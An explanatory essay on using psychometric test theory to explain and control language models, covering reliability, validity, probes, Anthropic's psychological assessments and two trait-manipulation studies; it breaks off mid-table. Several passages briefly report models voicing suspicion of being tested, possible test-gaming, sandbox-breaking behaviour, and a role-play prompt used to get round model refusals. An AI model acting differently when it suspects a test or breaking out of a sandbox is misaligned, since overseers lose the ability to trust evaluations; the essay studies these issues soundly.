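# Psychological Test Theory as a Means of Explaining and Controlling AI Models

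## Psychological tests, scores and language models

Psychometrics, or test theory, is the theory and practice of measuring psychological attributes with tests and checking whether the measurements are sound. Psychologists cannot observe attributes such as anxiety or reasoning ability directly, so they infer them from responses to questions and tasks. They have debated for about a century when that inference is justified.

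Psychologists developed test theory for people, but its use on machines is almost as old as artificial intelligence. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) traces this use to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests. By the early 2000s, some researchers spoke of "psychometric AI", the pursuit of systems that excel on every established test of mental ability. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, made the idea practical because they can read and answer questionnaires written for people. Researchers have since given them tests of personality, values, moral judgement and reasoning, and some hope to use the scores to explain and change a model's behaviour. Whether that can work depends on what a test score is.

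### From items to a score

The IPIP, short for International Personality Item Pool, is an online collection of statements for personality tests. One of its short questionnaires has four statements, or items, for neuroticism, the tendency to be anxious, irritable and easily upset. Respondents rate how well each item describes them, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). One person's answers might look like this:

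| Item | Keying | Rating | Rating after recoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have frequent mood swings | forward | 4 | 4 |
| Get upset easily | forward | 5 | 5 |
| Am relaxed most of the time | reverse | 2 | 4 |
| Seldom feel blue | reverse | 3 | 3 |

Agreement with a forward-keyed item counts towards neuroticism, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item counts against it. Before combining the ratings, the researcher subtracts each reverse-keyed rating from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. The IPIP scoring rule is then to add up the four numbers, which gives 16. Other researchers take the mean, as *Prevalence and characteristics of childfree adults in Michigan (USA)* does, and would report 4.0. Both methods rank the respondents in the same order.

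Someone who rates all four statements "very accurate" gets 5, 5, 1 and 1 after recoding, which gives a mean of 3, the midpoint of the scale. Test authors write reverse-keyed items partly to limit the distortion from response bias, the tendency to answer towards one end of the scale regardless of the item's content.

The 4.0 describes the four ratings. Neuroticism is the construct, the underlying attribute that the test is meant to measure. Ye and colleagues explain that psychometricians tend to think of the link between neuroticism and the ratings as causal, meaning that differences in people's neuroticism lead them to answer differently.

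### True scores, error and reliability

Had the same person filled in the questionnaire a day later, the mean might have been 3.75 or 4.25. Classical test theory, the framework that most applied researchers use, starts from that wobble:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the observed score, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is random error. In *Part II*, Sijtsma and Pfadt (2021) define the true score as the average score a respondent would get over independent repetitions of the same test under the same conditions. Error is the difference between an observed score and that average. It is zero on average and does not correlate with the true score.

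"True" is a misleading word here because it only means repeatable. Respondents who always play down their mood swings have true scores that are too low for their neuroticism, and repeating the test will not reveal this, because the distortion is part of $T$, not $E$.

Several items are better than one because random errors in different directions tend to cancel. *Scale validation in applied health research* questions this reasoning because items could count as repetitions of one measurement only if respondents returned to their earlier state after every answer, and people do not.

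Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true scores:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\sigma_T^2}{\sigma_X^2} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_E^2}{\sigma_X^2}$$

If the observed scores in a group have a variance of 0.50, of which 0.15 is error variance, reliability is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Reliability depends on the group as well as the test. If respondents hardly differ in neuroticism, the true-score variance $\sigma_T^2$ is smaller but the error variance is unchanged, so the same questionnaire is less reliable.

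Researchers can't observe $T$, so they estimate reliability from correlations. They give the same test twice (test-retest reliability) or give two equivalent versions of it (parallel forms). The IPIP lists a correlation of 0.69 over one year for the four neuroticism items, though this may be below 1 partly because the people themselves changed.

Cronbach's alpha needs only one sitting. For a test of $k$ items, where $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of item $j$ and $\sigma_X^2$ the variance of the summed score,

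$$\alpha = \frac{k}{k-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sigma_j^2}{\sigma_X^2}\right)$$

If the items have nothing to do with one another, the variance of the sum equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is zero. The more they rise and fall together across respondents, the larger the variance of the sum and the higher the alpha. Take four recoded items, each with a variance of 1, and let every pair correlate at 0.4. The item variances add up to 4. Each of the six pairs adds twice its covariance, 4.8 in all, so $\sigma_X^2$ is 8.8 and

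$$\alpha = \frac{4}{3}\left(1 - \frac{4}{8.8}\right) \approx 0.73$$

Real four-item neuroticism scales are close to that. The Michigan survey found 0.72, and *Disentangling the within- and between-person effects of personality on income* found values from 0.69 to 0.73 with a seven-point scale. *Assessing Satisfaction With Online Courses* gives 0.70 as the usual minimum; test makers aim for 0.8 or 0.9 when the score will be used to diagnose individuals.

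Alpha also rises with the number of items. *Statistical power as a function of Cronbach alpha of instrument questionnaire items* gives alpha as $k\rho / (1 + (k-1)\rho)$ for $k$ items that all correlate at $\rho$. At a correlation of 0.4, eight items give an alpha of 0.84 and twenty give 0.93. With a hundred items, a correlation of only 0.1 is enough for 0.92.

Sijtsma and Pfadt argue that alpha should be used only as a lower bound to reliability, although people often take a high alpha as proof that the items measure one thing. They imagine a nonsensical test that adds up shoe size, intelligence and blood sugar. Each adult would get nearly the same total every time, so reliability would be close to 1, but alpha would be close to 0 because the parts are unrelated.

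Alpha can also mislead in the other direction. In a modified version of the four-item example, the two forward-keyed items correlate at 0.8, as do the two reverse-keyed items, but each forward-keyed item correlates at only 0.2 with each reverse-keyed item. The covariances still contribute 4.8 and alpha is still 0.73, even though the questionnaire now looks like two short tests combined.

Factor analysis can tell these cases apart. It looks for a small number of unobserved variables, or factors, that would account for the correlations between the items. With a single factor $F$, Widaman and Revelle (2022), in *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement*, model the answer to item $j$ in essentially this way:

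$$X_j = \nu_j + \lambda_j F + \varepsilon_j$$

Here $\nu_j$ is the item's average, $\lambda_j$ is its loading (how strongly answers to it move with the factor) and $\varepsilon_j$ is what is left over. When all pairs correlate at 0.4, one factor with loadings of about 0.63 reproduces the pattern, because 0.63 times 0.63 is roughly 0.4. No set of loadings on one factor reproduces the pattern of 0.8 and 0.2, so the analyst needs two factors, and a single total may then misrepresent what the questionnaire measures. The mathematics does not determine what the factors are. For example, a split between forward- and reverse-keyed items may come from two traits, or from one trait plus a habit of answering in a certain way.

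Many psychologists divide personality into five broad traits, the Big Five, based on factor analyses of how people describe themselves and others. *Assessing Satisfaction With Online Courses* describes people who score high on extraversion as active and talkative, on agreeableness as trustful and kind, on conscientiousness as organized and diligent, on neuroticism as anxious and prone to anger, and on openness to experience as creative and introspective. Most personality tests of language models use a Big Five questionnaire or a closely related one.

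### Validity

A reliable score can still measure the wrong thing. Shoe size, for example, is highly repeatable but doesn't indicate how neurotic someone is. Evidence that a score means what its users take it to mean is called evidence of validity.

Shepard (2016) defines validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. This is the consensus definition from *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which the American Educational Research Association (AERA) publishes with two other professional bodies. Validity so defined depends on how the scores are interpreted and used. A short neuroticism scale may be good enough for comparing group averages in a survey but far too crude for deciding whom to treat. Theorists used to assign a separate type of validity to each type of test, such as content validity to school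 examinations. Shepard recounts that reforms beginning in the 1970s ended this practice, and theorists now treat the old types as kinds of evidence for a single claim.

Content evidence concerns whether the items cover the construct and whether answering them requires anything else. *How Do We Evaluate Large Language Models?* (Fauss, 2025) gives the example of an algebra question about tennis, which a pupil should be able to solve without knowing the rules of tennis. The four neuroticism items above don't fully cover their construct, since they hardly touch on anger.

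Convergent evidence is a high correlation with other measures of the same construct. It is stronger when the measures use different methods, such as self-reports and ratings by friends, because two self-reports may correlate only because the respondent has the same answering habits on both. Discriminant evidence is the absence of high correlations with measures of different constructs. A neuroticism score that correlated as strongly with vocabulary as with an anxiety scale would be flawed.

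Criterion evidence relates the score to something outside the test. Fauss cites the SAT, the American college admission test, whose scores correlate well with later academic success. He notes that this is difficult to apply to a language model, which can get an excellent SAT score but will not go to college, so it has no later academic success for the score to predict. Comparing groups requires another kind of evidence, for measurement invariance, which means that respondents with the same level of the construct answer alike whichever group they belong to.

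### Putting items to a language model

A language model is a neural network that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next token is, a token being a word or part of a word. Ye and colleagues write

$$P(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = f(x_{<t};\, \theta)$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text so far and $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, typically billions of numbers that training has set. To generate text, a program picks a token, appends it and repeats the computation. The program may draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, with a temperature setting that controls how varied the output is. Or it may always take the most probable token, which researchers call greedy decoding, and the same input then yields the same output every time.

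Developers first train the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of books, articles and websites. The resulting base model continues text, so it may well follow a list of questionnaire items with more items. Further training on human-written examples and human judgements of its output turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which responds to the input as a request. Most public chatbots and most models in the test studies are instruction-tuned. A researcher can also write a persona into the input, such as a nervous fifty-year-old accountant, and the answers may shift accordingly.

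Researchers commonly keep the human item and reformat it as a prompt, the text that goes into the model, containing an instruction, the statement, the five options and a request for one number. But under the IPIP's standard instructions, people describe themselves in relation to others of their own sex and roughly their own age, and it is hard to say what that comparison would be for a language model.

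The simplest way to get an answer is to let the model generate text and look for the number in it. Free text also allows open questions. Some researchers rewrite self-report items as requests for advice, then score the replies by counting words or by having people or another model rate them. This is closer to how people use chatbots, but the scoring is harder to standardize.

Researchers can also use the probabilities of the answer options instead of the generated text. Suppose that after "I get upset easily" the tokens 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.45 and 0.20. Greedy decoding gives the answer 4. The probability-weighted average is 3.65, which also reflects the 0.55 probability of the other answers. This method suits base models, whose text may contain no usable answer, but it requires access to the probabilities, which a commercial provider may not give.

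Forced choice changes the item itself by setting two or more statements side by side, such as "I get upset easily" and "I make a mess of things". The model has to pick the one that fits best, with no neutral option. The response format can affect the results. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which token probabilities and forced choices disagreed, and others in which free-form replies about values and politics differed from the forced choices.

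Alpha and factor analysis need a group of respondents who differ, and a single model is not obviously a group. Many researchers create one by placing different personas or rewordings before the items and counting each version as a respondent. Others treat the model as an individual and check whether its answers stay the same when they reorder the options or rephrase the question. A high alpha from the first design means that answers to the items vary together as the model plays different characters, but it is no evidence that the model has a steady character of its own.

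A model suits classical test theory better than a person does in one respect, because the researcher can start every item with an empty context so that earlier answers don't affect later ones. If the researcher also uses greedy decoding, random error disappears and the model gives the same answer at every repetition, but it may still answer differently when the wording changes slightly. Ye and colleagues keep the word "construct" for models, but use it only to mean a systematic pattern in the responses, without claiming that a psychological state lies behind it.

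### Benchmarks and probes

Most of what developers publish about a model's abilities comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, usually with known solutions. The score is typically the share of tasks the model solves, which makes it easy to rank many models on the same tasks. Because benchmarks tend to be long, their scores are usually reliable. According to Ye and colleagues, it is less clear what the scores measure, since the builders often start from a collection of tasks and only vaguely define the ability they want to test. A set of arithmetic problems may be treated as a test of mathematical reasoning although nobody has checked whether models reason through the problems or match familiar patterns. Fauss adds that scores depend on how the user prompts the model, that benchmarks saturate (all recent models come close to full marks), and that their tasks leak into the training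 data. Some researchers now analyse benchmark results with item response theory, which models the probability of each answer from the respondent's ability level and the properties of the item.

A probe is a simple statistical model that reads some property of a text or an answer from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the network computes while it processes the text. To build one, a researcher collects texts labelled for the property, such as true and false statements, runs each through the language model and records the activations $h$ at one layer. The researcher then fits a classifier, often just a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ with a cut-off at zero, and tests it on new texts. If it sorts those correctly, the property can be read from the activations, and the weights $w$ give a direction associated with it. Researchers can also try to steer the model by adding such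 a direction to its activations as it runs and observing how the output changes. Without some intervention of this kind, a successful probe does not establish whether the model uses the information to produce its answer. Any flaws in the labels also carry over to the probe. To train a probe for neuroticism, a researcher needs texts already sorted by neuroticism, and so needs a way to measure it first.

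## The argument for using tests to explain and control models

People who deploy a language model want to know how it will behave in situations nobody has tested, why it behaves as it does, and how to change it. Some researchers think psychological tests can help with all three. Spelled out, their case rests on five premises:

1. A model has tendencies stable enough to measure.
2. The test measures an identified construct in the model.
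3. The score predicts behaviour outside the test.
4. The score helps to explain that behaviour.
5. Interventions guided by the score change behaviour as intended.

Suppose a shop's chatbot sometimes approves unjustified refunds. Engineers give several candidate models a questionnaire for agreeableness and find that some score much higher than others. Premise 1 holds if each model gets about the same score when the engineers reword the questions or repeat the test a week later. Premise 2 holds if the scores differ because the models differ in agreeableness, and not in something else that affects the answers. Premise 3 holds if the high scorers approve more unjustified refunds, and premise 4 holds if agreeableness is part of the reason. The engineers might then use the questionnaire to train a less agreeable model. Premise 5 holds if that model approves fewer unjustified refunds and still pays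 the justified ones.

### What each conclusion needs

| Conclusion | Premises it needs |
|---|---|
| The score can predict behaviour | 1 and 3 |
| The score can explain behaviour | 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| The score can guide control of behaviour | 1, 3 and 5 |

Prediction requires less than explanation or control. If the questionnaire had no reverse-keyed items and some of the models tended to agree with whatever they were given, those models would get high agreeableness scores. They might also give in to customers who demand money. The engineers could then predict refunds from the score even though it measures response bias and premise 2 is false. They would need data on refunds to check the prediction, but no theory of agreeableness.

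In that case agreeableness would be the wrong explanation for the refunds. The explanation can also fail when the questionnaire is sound. For example, one supplier might train its models to be warm and, separately, to settle complaints quickly. Its models would score high on agreeableness and pay out a lot of refunds, but making them less warm would not change the refunds. A trait explains a behaviour only if the trait contributes to the behaviour, and a correlation cannot establish that.

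The engineers can control a model without explaining its behaviour. If unjustified refunds fall whenever they train the model to score lower, they have what they wanted, whatever the score measures. But a score that predicts refunds well may still be of little use for controlling them. Training a model on the questionnaire's own items may change only its answers to those items, in which case the score no longer predicts refunds. The engineers therefore have to count refunds again after each intervention. Since they have to do this anyway, the questionnaire is worth using only if it takes less work than reviewing thousands of conversations, or if it helps them detect changes in behaviour that they weren't counting.

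### The case from training text

The argument for the first two premises starts from how developers train models. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2024), in *AI Psychometrics*, point out that the training text carries traces of its many authors' personalities, values and biases. They argue that a model trained on this text will acquire psychological traits of its own, whether or not anyone intends it to. These traits may then affect its output when, for example, a company uses it to screen job applicants.

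The researchers tested this on older language models, mostly relatives of a 2018 model called BERT, which are better suited to classifying text than to conversation. For each questionnaire item, a model computed the probability that each answer option followed from the statement, and they combined these probabilities into scores. Six English-language models had similar scores on a Big Five questionnaire, with high agreeableness and extraversion and low neuroticism. On a questionnaire about moral norms, the models tended to score higher on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans do.

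These results give only limited support to premise 1. Pellert and colleagues left out GPT-3 and ChatGPT partly because the output of such models varies from run to run and depends on the order of examples in the prompt. Premise 1 holds only if models lack this kind of instability. One multilingual model also scored as more agreeable in English than in German. Pellert and colleagues suggest that such differences could come from the translation of the items or from the training text in each language.

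The argument has a further gap, because a model trained on text by countless authors with every sort of personality may learn to imitate all of them without having a profile of its own. For recent chatbots, though, proponents can point to a second source of stable tendencies, because some developers now shape a model's character on purpose. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models using *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour the company intends them to have. Anthropic uses terms such as "virtue" and "wisdom" for the models partly for a reason close to Pellert's, namely that it expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts because so much of the training text is human. Deliberately training one character is a better reason to expect stable tendencies than exposing a model to everyone's writing. However, Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might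 not always match the document, so somebody still has to measure it.

Pellert and colleagues make much weaker claims about the later premises. They call for more research on how a model's traits affect its behaviour in practical tasks, which their own demonstrations don't test. On control, they say that if the assessments prove valid and robust, it may be feasible to alter a model's traits deliberately to reduce bias or "dark" traits such as narcissism.

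### The case from the limits of other methods

In *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue that benchmarks neither predict how a model will do on new tasks nor explain why it succeeds at some and fails at others. BIG-Bench, for example, has more than 200 tasks, including some on biology and medicine, but it cannot cover everything doctors might ask of a general medical assistant. Wang and colleagues propose measuring a small number of constructs that underlie many tasks, such as clinical reasoning and communication. They write that if a system had excellent scores on the right constructs, evaluators could confidently predict how it would perform even in medical practices that do not exist yet.

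That is a very strong version of premise 3, and much of the support Wang and colleagues offer for it comes from research on people. Psychologists can predict school grades partly from cognitive ability and self-esteem, and job satisfaction partly from personality. This is a good reason to look for similar constructs in models, but it doesn't show that models have them. Wang and colleagues themselves warn against giving models human tests unchanged, and they want researchers to identify whatever constructs AI systems have, human-like or not.

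Reuben, Slobodin and colleagues (2024) address explanation and control more directly in *Assessment and Manipulation of Latent Constructs in Pre-trained Language Models*. They argue that current explanation techniques struggle to help people understand and correct a model's behaviour. One of their examples is SHAP, a feature-attribution method that assigns each part of an input a share of the responsibility for the output. In the shop, SHAP might attribute one refund mainly to the word "disappointed" in the customer's message, but the engineers would still not know whether the model generally gives in to customers. Reuben and colleagues propose using adapted questionnaires to measure constructs such as anxiety, and further training to change those constructs. They do not demonstrate that the older techniques are weak, and they use explanation techniques to help validate their own test, so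 the two kinds of method may work better together.

Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, argue more broadly that researchers should study models as psychologists study people, by relating their inputs to their outputs. They prefer experiments to questionnaires. In an experiment, the researcher predicts how a model would behave with and without a certain construct, and adds control conditions to rule out other explanations for the behaviour. They say self-report scores depend so much on the prompt that researchers should treat them as describing a model under a particular prompt, not the model in general.

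This narrows premise 1 considerably. A questionnaire may be able to measure only a tendency of the model and its instructions together, so a shop that rewrites its chatbot's instructions would have to test it again. A new version of the model raises the same problem. Hagendorff and colleagues cite several studies in which human-like reasoning biases were frequent in one generation of models and had largely disappeared in the next, although they add that the newer models may have seen the test problems in training.

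### Weak and strong readings

All these researchers speak of constructs or traits in models, but they don't all mean the same thing by these terms. On a weak reading, a score summarises a model's output, so a high agreeableness score means only that the model tends to produce agreeable answers. On a strong reading, the score measures something inside the model that produces both its test answers and its behaviour elsewhere.

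Ye and colleagues explicitly choose the weak reading, using "construct" only for a systematic pattern in responses. They argue that measuring and controlling such patterns is valuable for safety and for users, whatever the model may be like inside. They acknowledge an unresolved debate about whether psychological tests capture meaningful latent patterns in models or sophisticated statistical mimicry. The drawback of the weak reading is that it gives up the usual psychometric view that the trait causes the answers.

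The weak reading is enough for prediction and control, because a pattern in a model's output can continue into new conversations and engineers can try to change it. It explains much less. If "agreeable" only means that the model tends to give in, then "it gave in because it is agreeable" nearly repeats the observation. The statement does add that one refund is part of a wider pattern, which makes it less likely that the customer happened to use unusual wording that misled the model. But it doesn't explain where the pattern comes from.

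Hagendorff and colleagues expect more from psychological terms. They contrast "thin" descriptions, which refer only to the network's internal workings, with "thick" ones, which add terms such as reasoning or intuition. They argue that a thick description can explain more even when no set of activations corresponds to the term. They note that we also explain people's behaviour by mental states that do not map directly onto specific sets of neurons. This position lies between the two readings, since it allows researchers to postulate unobserved states in a model without having to locate them.

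Wang and colleagues are closer to the strong reading because they look for constructs that underlie performance. Pellert and colleagues are harder to classify. They call the traits metaphorical and say that models "exhibit (or mimic)" them, but also expect the traits to influence models' behavior, which a mere metaphor couldn't do.

### An actor answering in character

A cheerful actor is playing a nervous clerk. The director asks the actor to answer the four IPIP neuroticism items as the clerk would, and the mean score is 4.75 out of 5.

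On the weak reading, nothing is wrong with this score. It summarises the answers correctly and should be much the same next week. It also predicts that the clerk will fret and fidget on stage. The director can use it for control by rewriting the part, then repeating the questionnaire to check whether the clerk has become calmer. Premises 1, 3 and 5 may all be true as long as the actor stays in character.

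The score is wrong as a measure of the actor's own neuroticism, and it does not help predict how the actor will react to missing the last train home. The answers did have an internal cause, the actor's knowledge of the part and skill at playing it, but neither of these is neuroticism. Someone who defends the strong reading therefore has to identify the cause of the answers and give evidence that it is the construct named on the test, since the fact that the answers must have some internal cause does not establish this.

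A language model may have no private self behind the role it plays. If its developer has trained it to play one character in almost every conversation, that character's score may be all users need. But the score will mislead people if the model behaves differently in long conversations, with odd prompts or on unfamiliar tasks, which is when they most need a warning. Researchers can check for this by varying the role and the setting and seeing what stays the same.

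The test itself may also prompt the model to play a role. *AIPsychoBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often refuse to answer human questionnaires, and uses a short role-playing prompt to get round this. The prompt produces more answers but makes it less clear whether they are the model's or the role's. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, suspects that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 did well on the company's welfare and alignment tests mainly because it is "the best test taker". Mowshowitz also warns, in *Mythos 5.1, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5*, that investigators may mistake one of a model's many masks for the true model. These are one observer's impressions rather than measurements, but they describe the same problem as the actor's questionnaire.

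### Claimed advantages over benchmarks and probes

Proponents say that psychological tests improve on benchmarks in several ways:

- They predict performance on tasks that nobody has tested.
- They explain why a model does well on some tasks and badly on others.
- They come with established procedures for checking reliability and validity.
- They cover personality, values and attitudes, which have no correct answers to count.

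The first two claims compare tests with benchmarks, so researchers can only settle them by checking how well each predicts or explains the same behaviour. The third is more about the discipline than about any particular test, because a questionnaire shown to be reliable in people may not be reliable at all when a model answers it. The fourth is true of the topics the questionnaires cover, but whether the answers measure a model's values is the issue in premise 2.

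Hagendorff and colleagues see mostly practical advantages in behavioural tests over probes and other studies of a model's internals. Outsiders can test commercial models whose activations they cannot inspect. The tests also work well on very large models, and many interesting behaviours appear only at that size. They directly measure the behaviour users encounter, which is often too complex to predict from present knowledge of the internals. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) recommends combining behavioural experiments with interpretability research, the study of how networks work internally.

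### Psychological assessment at Anthropic

At least one large developer now publishes psychological assessments of its own models. In April 2026 Anthropic released a system card, a long document on a model's testing and behaviour, for Claude Mythos Preview. The psychological assessment included automated interviews, probes for emotions in the model's activations, and an evaluation by an outside clinical psychiatrist.

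*Overview*, a published summary of the card, describes about 20 hours of psychodynamic sessions, an interview style that grew out of psychoanalysis. The psychiatrist found a relatively healthy personality organisation, with concerns about being alone and about the discontinuity of the model's identity. Psychological defences appeared in 2% of responses, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude Opus 4. Root.cz's *Anhropic poslal svoji AI k psychiatrovi* adds that the assessment found no psychiatric disorder. Before using the 2% as a psychometric test score, researchers would want to know whether a second clinician would count the same responses as defences, and whether the figure is related to the model's behaviour outside the sessions.

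Anthropic mainly wanted to examine the model's welfare. According to *Section 5*, a companion summary of the welfare chapter, the company thinks it increasingly likely that models have some form of experience that matters in itself. It also has a practical motive, because a distressed model might act against its developers' intentions, and shaping its psychology towards wellbeing might make it safer. This motive depends on premises 4 and 5, because distress would have to contribute to bad behaviour and reducing distress would have to improve that behaviour.

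The card also contains something close to a self-report test. Anthropic gave four models the text of the constitution and repeatedly asked each one whether it endorsed the document. Mythos Preview opened with "yes" in all 25 of its responses, while Claude Haiku 4.5 explicitly endorsed the document in 16% of its responses. In every endorsement, Mythos Preview also mentioned that it is circular to ask a model to judge the document it was trained on. A psychometrician would make the same objection, because the answers may reflect little more than training on the document.

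In another study, Anthropic had each model hold 200 open-ended conversations with a second copy of itself. The models differed in their favourite topics and their use of emoji, and Anthropic describes these differences as distinct "personalities". It also says it is unclear when such differences would count as personalities in a meaningful sense rather than as trained habits of style, so the study does not decide between the strong and weak readings.

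Later system cards continued the practice. MDZ's *El examen psicológico de Anthropic que revela inquietudes de la inteligencia artificial* reports that the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one model, included interviews and measurements of the model's preferences, and that the model expressed suspicion of being tested in 29% of cases. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found few surprises in the November 2026 welfare assessment, which again used automated interviews.

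*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than Anthropic's other recent models. Anthropic therefore regards test results as a less certain guide to what the two models will do outside tests. According to the article, the company instead draws on evidence from monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The article does not list personality or trait scores among this evidence.

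## Two studies that measured a trait and then changed it

If a questionnaire measures a real trait in a language model, changing that trait should change the score. Two teams have tested this. Reuben and colleagues measured anxiety, depression and "sense of coherence" in 88 small models, then trained seven of them further on depressive, hopeful or hateful text. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, gave Big Five questionnaires to 18 much larger models, then raised or lowered each trait by adding adjectives to the prompt.

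### From a questionnaire item to sentence pairs

Most of the 88 models are relatives of BERT with about 110 million parameters, and they can't answer a question in words. Reuben and colleagues therefore used natural language inference, as Pellert and colleagues had done. The model receives two sentences and estimates the probability that the second follows from the first, called the entailment score. Fourteen of the models could already do this task. For the other 74, the team added a classifier and trained it together with the model on MNLI, a standard collection of sentence pairs.

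Their method, EMPALC, splits each questionnaire item into parts. One item in the Sense of Coherence scale is "Has it happened that people whom you counted on disappointed you?" The scale measures how far people find their lives comprehensible, manageable and meaningful, so someone who answers "always" gets a low score on this item. The word "disappointed" expresses the respondent's stance, because the question would be neutral without it. The researchers added two words with a similar meaning, "deceived" and "failed", and three opposites, "backed", "helped" and "supported".

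The first sentence in each pair is "People whom I counted on … me", completed with one of six stance terms. The second is "It … happened to me", completed with one of eight frequency words ranging from "never" to "always". This one item therefore produces 48 sentence pairs. The three questionnaires together produced 1,408.

The pairs are deliberately ambiguous. If people disappointed someone once, it doesn't follow that they always do. Reuben and colleagues argue that a model that leans towards "always" anyway resembles a pessimist, who expects a bad event to happen again. If logic settled the question, every competent model would give the same answer, leaving no differences to measure. The rest of the sentence has to be neutral for the same reason. Beginning it with "Trustworthy people", for example, would bias any model's answers.

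The raw entailment scores are hard to interpret because they depend heavily on the frequency word. In the example that Reuben and colleagues give in their 2024 preprint, "often" gets a score above 0.85 after every stance term, good or bad. They remove such effects by normalising the scores twice with the softmax function, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$\text{softmax}(x_i) = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

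Take the pair "disappointed" and "always", with a raw score of 0.4087. The first softmax compares the six stance terms for the word "always". "Disappointed" gets a share of about 0.181, slightly more than the even share of 1/6, or 0.167. After repeating this for the other seven frequency words, the researchers apply a second softmax across the eight results for "disappointed". "Always" now gets 0.1261, where an even share would be 0.125. Some of the results for this item are:

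| Frequency word | "disappointed", raw | "disappointed", normalised | "supported", raw | "supported", normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rarely | 0.0066 | 0.1242 | 0.0054 | 0.1271 |
| often | 0.9438 | 0.1245 | 0.8978 | 0.1264 |
| very frequently | 0.6446 | 0.1272 | 0.1263 | 0.1206 |
| always | 0.4087 | 0.1261 | 0.0040 | 0.1215 |

The large raw scores for "often" have shrunk to about the even share. The model still slightly favors "very frequently" and "always" after "disappointed", and "rarely" after "supported". It therefore associates frequent events with disappointment a little more than with support.

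To get the item score, the researchers give each frequency word $l$ a weight $w_l$ and average over the terms that keep the item's original meaning:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_{s \in S^+}\sum_{l \in L} P(l \mid s)\, w_l}{|S^+| \cdot |L|}$$

Here $S^+$ contains "disappointed", "deceived" and "failed", $L$ contains the eight frequency words, and $P(l \mid s)$ is the normalised value. Reuben and colleagues include the three opposites in the first normalisation but not in the sum, because they think these words may represent a different construct. Frequent disappointment counts against coherence, so suppose the weights run from 8 for "never" down to 1 for "always". The item score is then about 0.558. A model with no preference among the frequency words would score 0.5625, so this model is very slightly low on coherence.

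Softmax pulls such numbers towards an even split, so differences between models are always small on this scale. The researchers therefore rescaled the questionnaire scores to fit a normal distribution across the 88 models. On the new scale, 0 is roughly the group average and one unit is roughly one standard deviation.

### One construct or three?

Reuben and colleagues treated each model as a separate respondent, so their sample was 88 models rather than one model playing 88 characters. Cronbach's alpha was 0.71 for the seven anxiety items, 0.92 for the nine depression items, and 0.92 for the thirteen coherence items.

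The researchers also checked whether words with the same meaning produced similar results within an item. They used the silhouette coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the original terms and their opposites form two clearly separate clusters. It averaged 0.91 for anxiety, 0.81 for depression and 0.79 for coherence. But it was only 0.04 for the worst model on the depression questionnaire, so that model's score depends a lot on which synonym the researchers chose.

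The scores were related as theories about people predict:

| Pair of scores | Correlation across the 88 models |
|---|---|
| Anxiety and depression | 0.765 |
| Anxiety and coherence | −0.752 |
| Depression and coherence | −0.849 |

Each correlation had a p-value below 0.001, meaning that if the scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would appear in fewer than one in a thousand samples. That calculation treats the models as independent, but about 86% of them use one of two designs, BERT or the closely related RoBERTa, and many may descend from the same few trained networks. The effective sample size could therefore be well below 88.

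The correlations may also be too strong for the researchers' purposes. Random error weakens the correlation between two scores, and a standard correction divides the correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. With alpha as the reliability, the value for anxiety and depression becomes

$$\frac{0.765}{\sqrt{0.71 \times 0.92}} \approx 0.95$$

The same correction gives correlations of about −0.93 between anxiety and coherence and −0.92 between depression and coherence. These values are somewhat inflated if alpha underestimates reliability, but they are so close to −1 that the questionnaires probably don't measure three separate constructs. Some overlap is expected, because anxious people are often depressed too, but here all three questionnaires may measure one thing, such as how readily a model associates bad events with words like "always".

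Reuben and colleagues considered this possibility. They correlated the entailment scores with the sentiment of the sentence pairs, meaning how positive or negative the wording was. The correlation was 0.713 for anxiety and 0.406 for depression. They conclude from this difference that the two questionnaires measure distinct constructs. But two tests can depend on sentiment to different degrees and still measure the same thing. A correlation of 0.713 is also high for something that is supposed to be incidental.

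### Training seven models on different moods

A correlation can't show what would happen if somebody changed the trait, so Reuben and colleagues ran an experiment with three kinds of text:

- 200 sentences in a depressive mood, which they generated with the model Llama 2 because ChatGPT refused to write them.
- 280 sentences expressing a strong sense of coherence, generated with ChatGPT.
- 1,003 negative sentences from a collection of hate speech and offensive language.

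They trained seven models on each kind by hiding words in the sentences and having the models predict them, going through the text 20 times. Then they gave the questionnaires again, using the same classifier as before. The average scores were:

| Training text | Score | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressive | Anxiety | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.015 |
| | Depression | −0.37 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
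| | Coherence | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.001 |
| High coherence | Anxiety | 0.06 | −0.27 | 0.005 |
| | Depression | −0.31 | −0.57 | 0.037 |
| | Coherence | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| Hateful | Anxiety | −0.16 | −0.10 | 0.386 |
| | Depression | −0.68 | −0.31 | 0.138 |
| | Coherence | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.060 |

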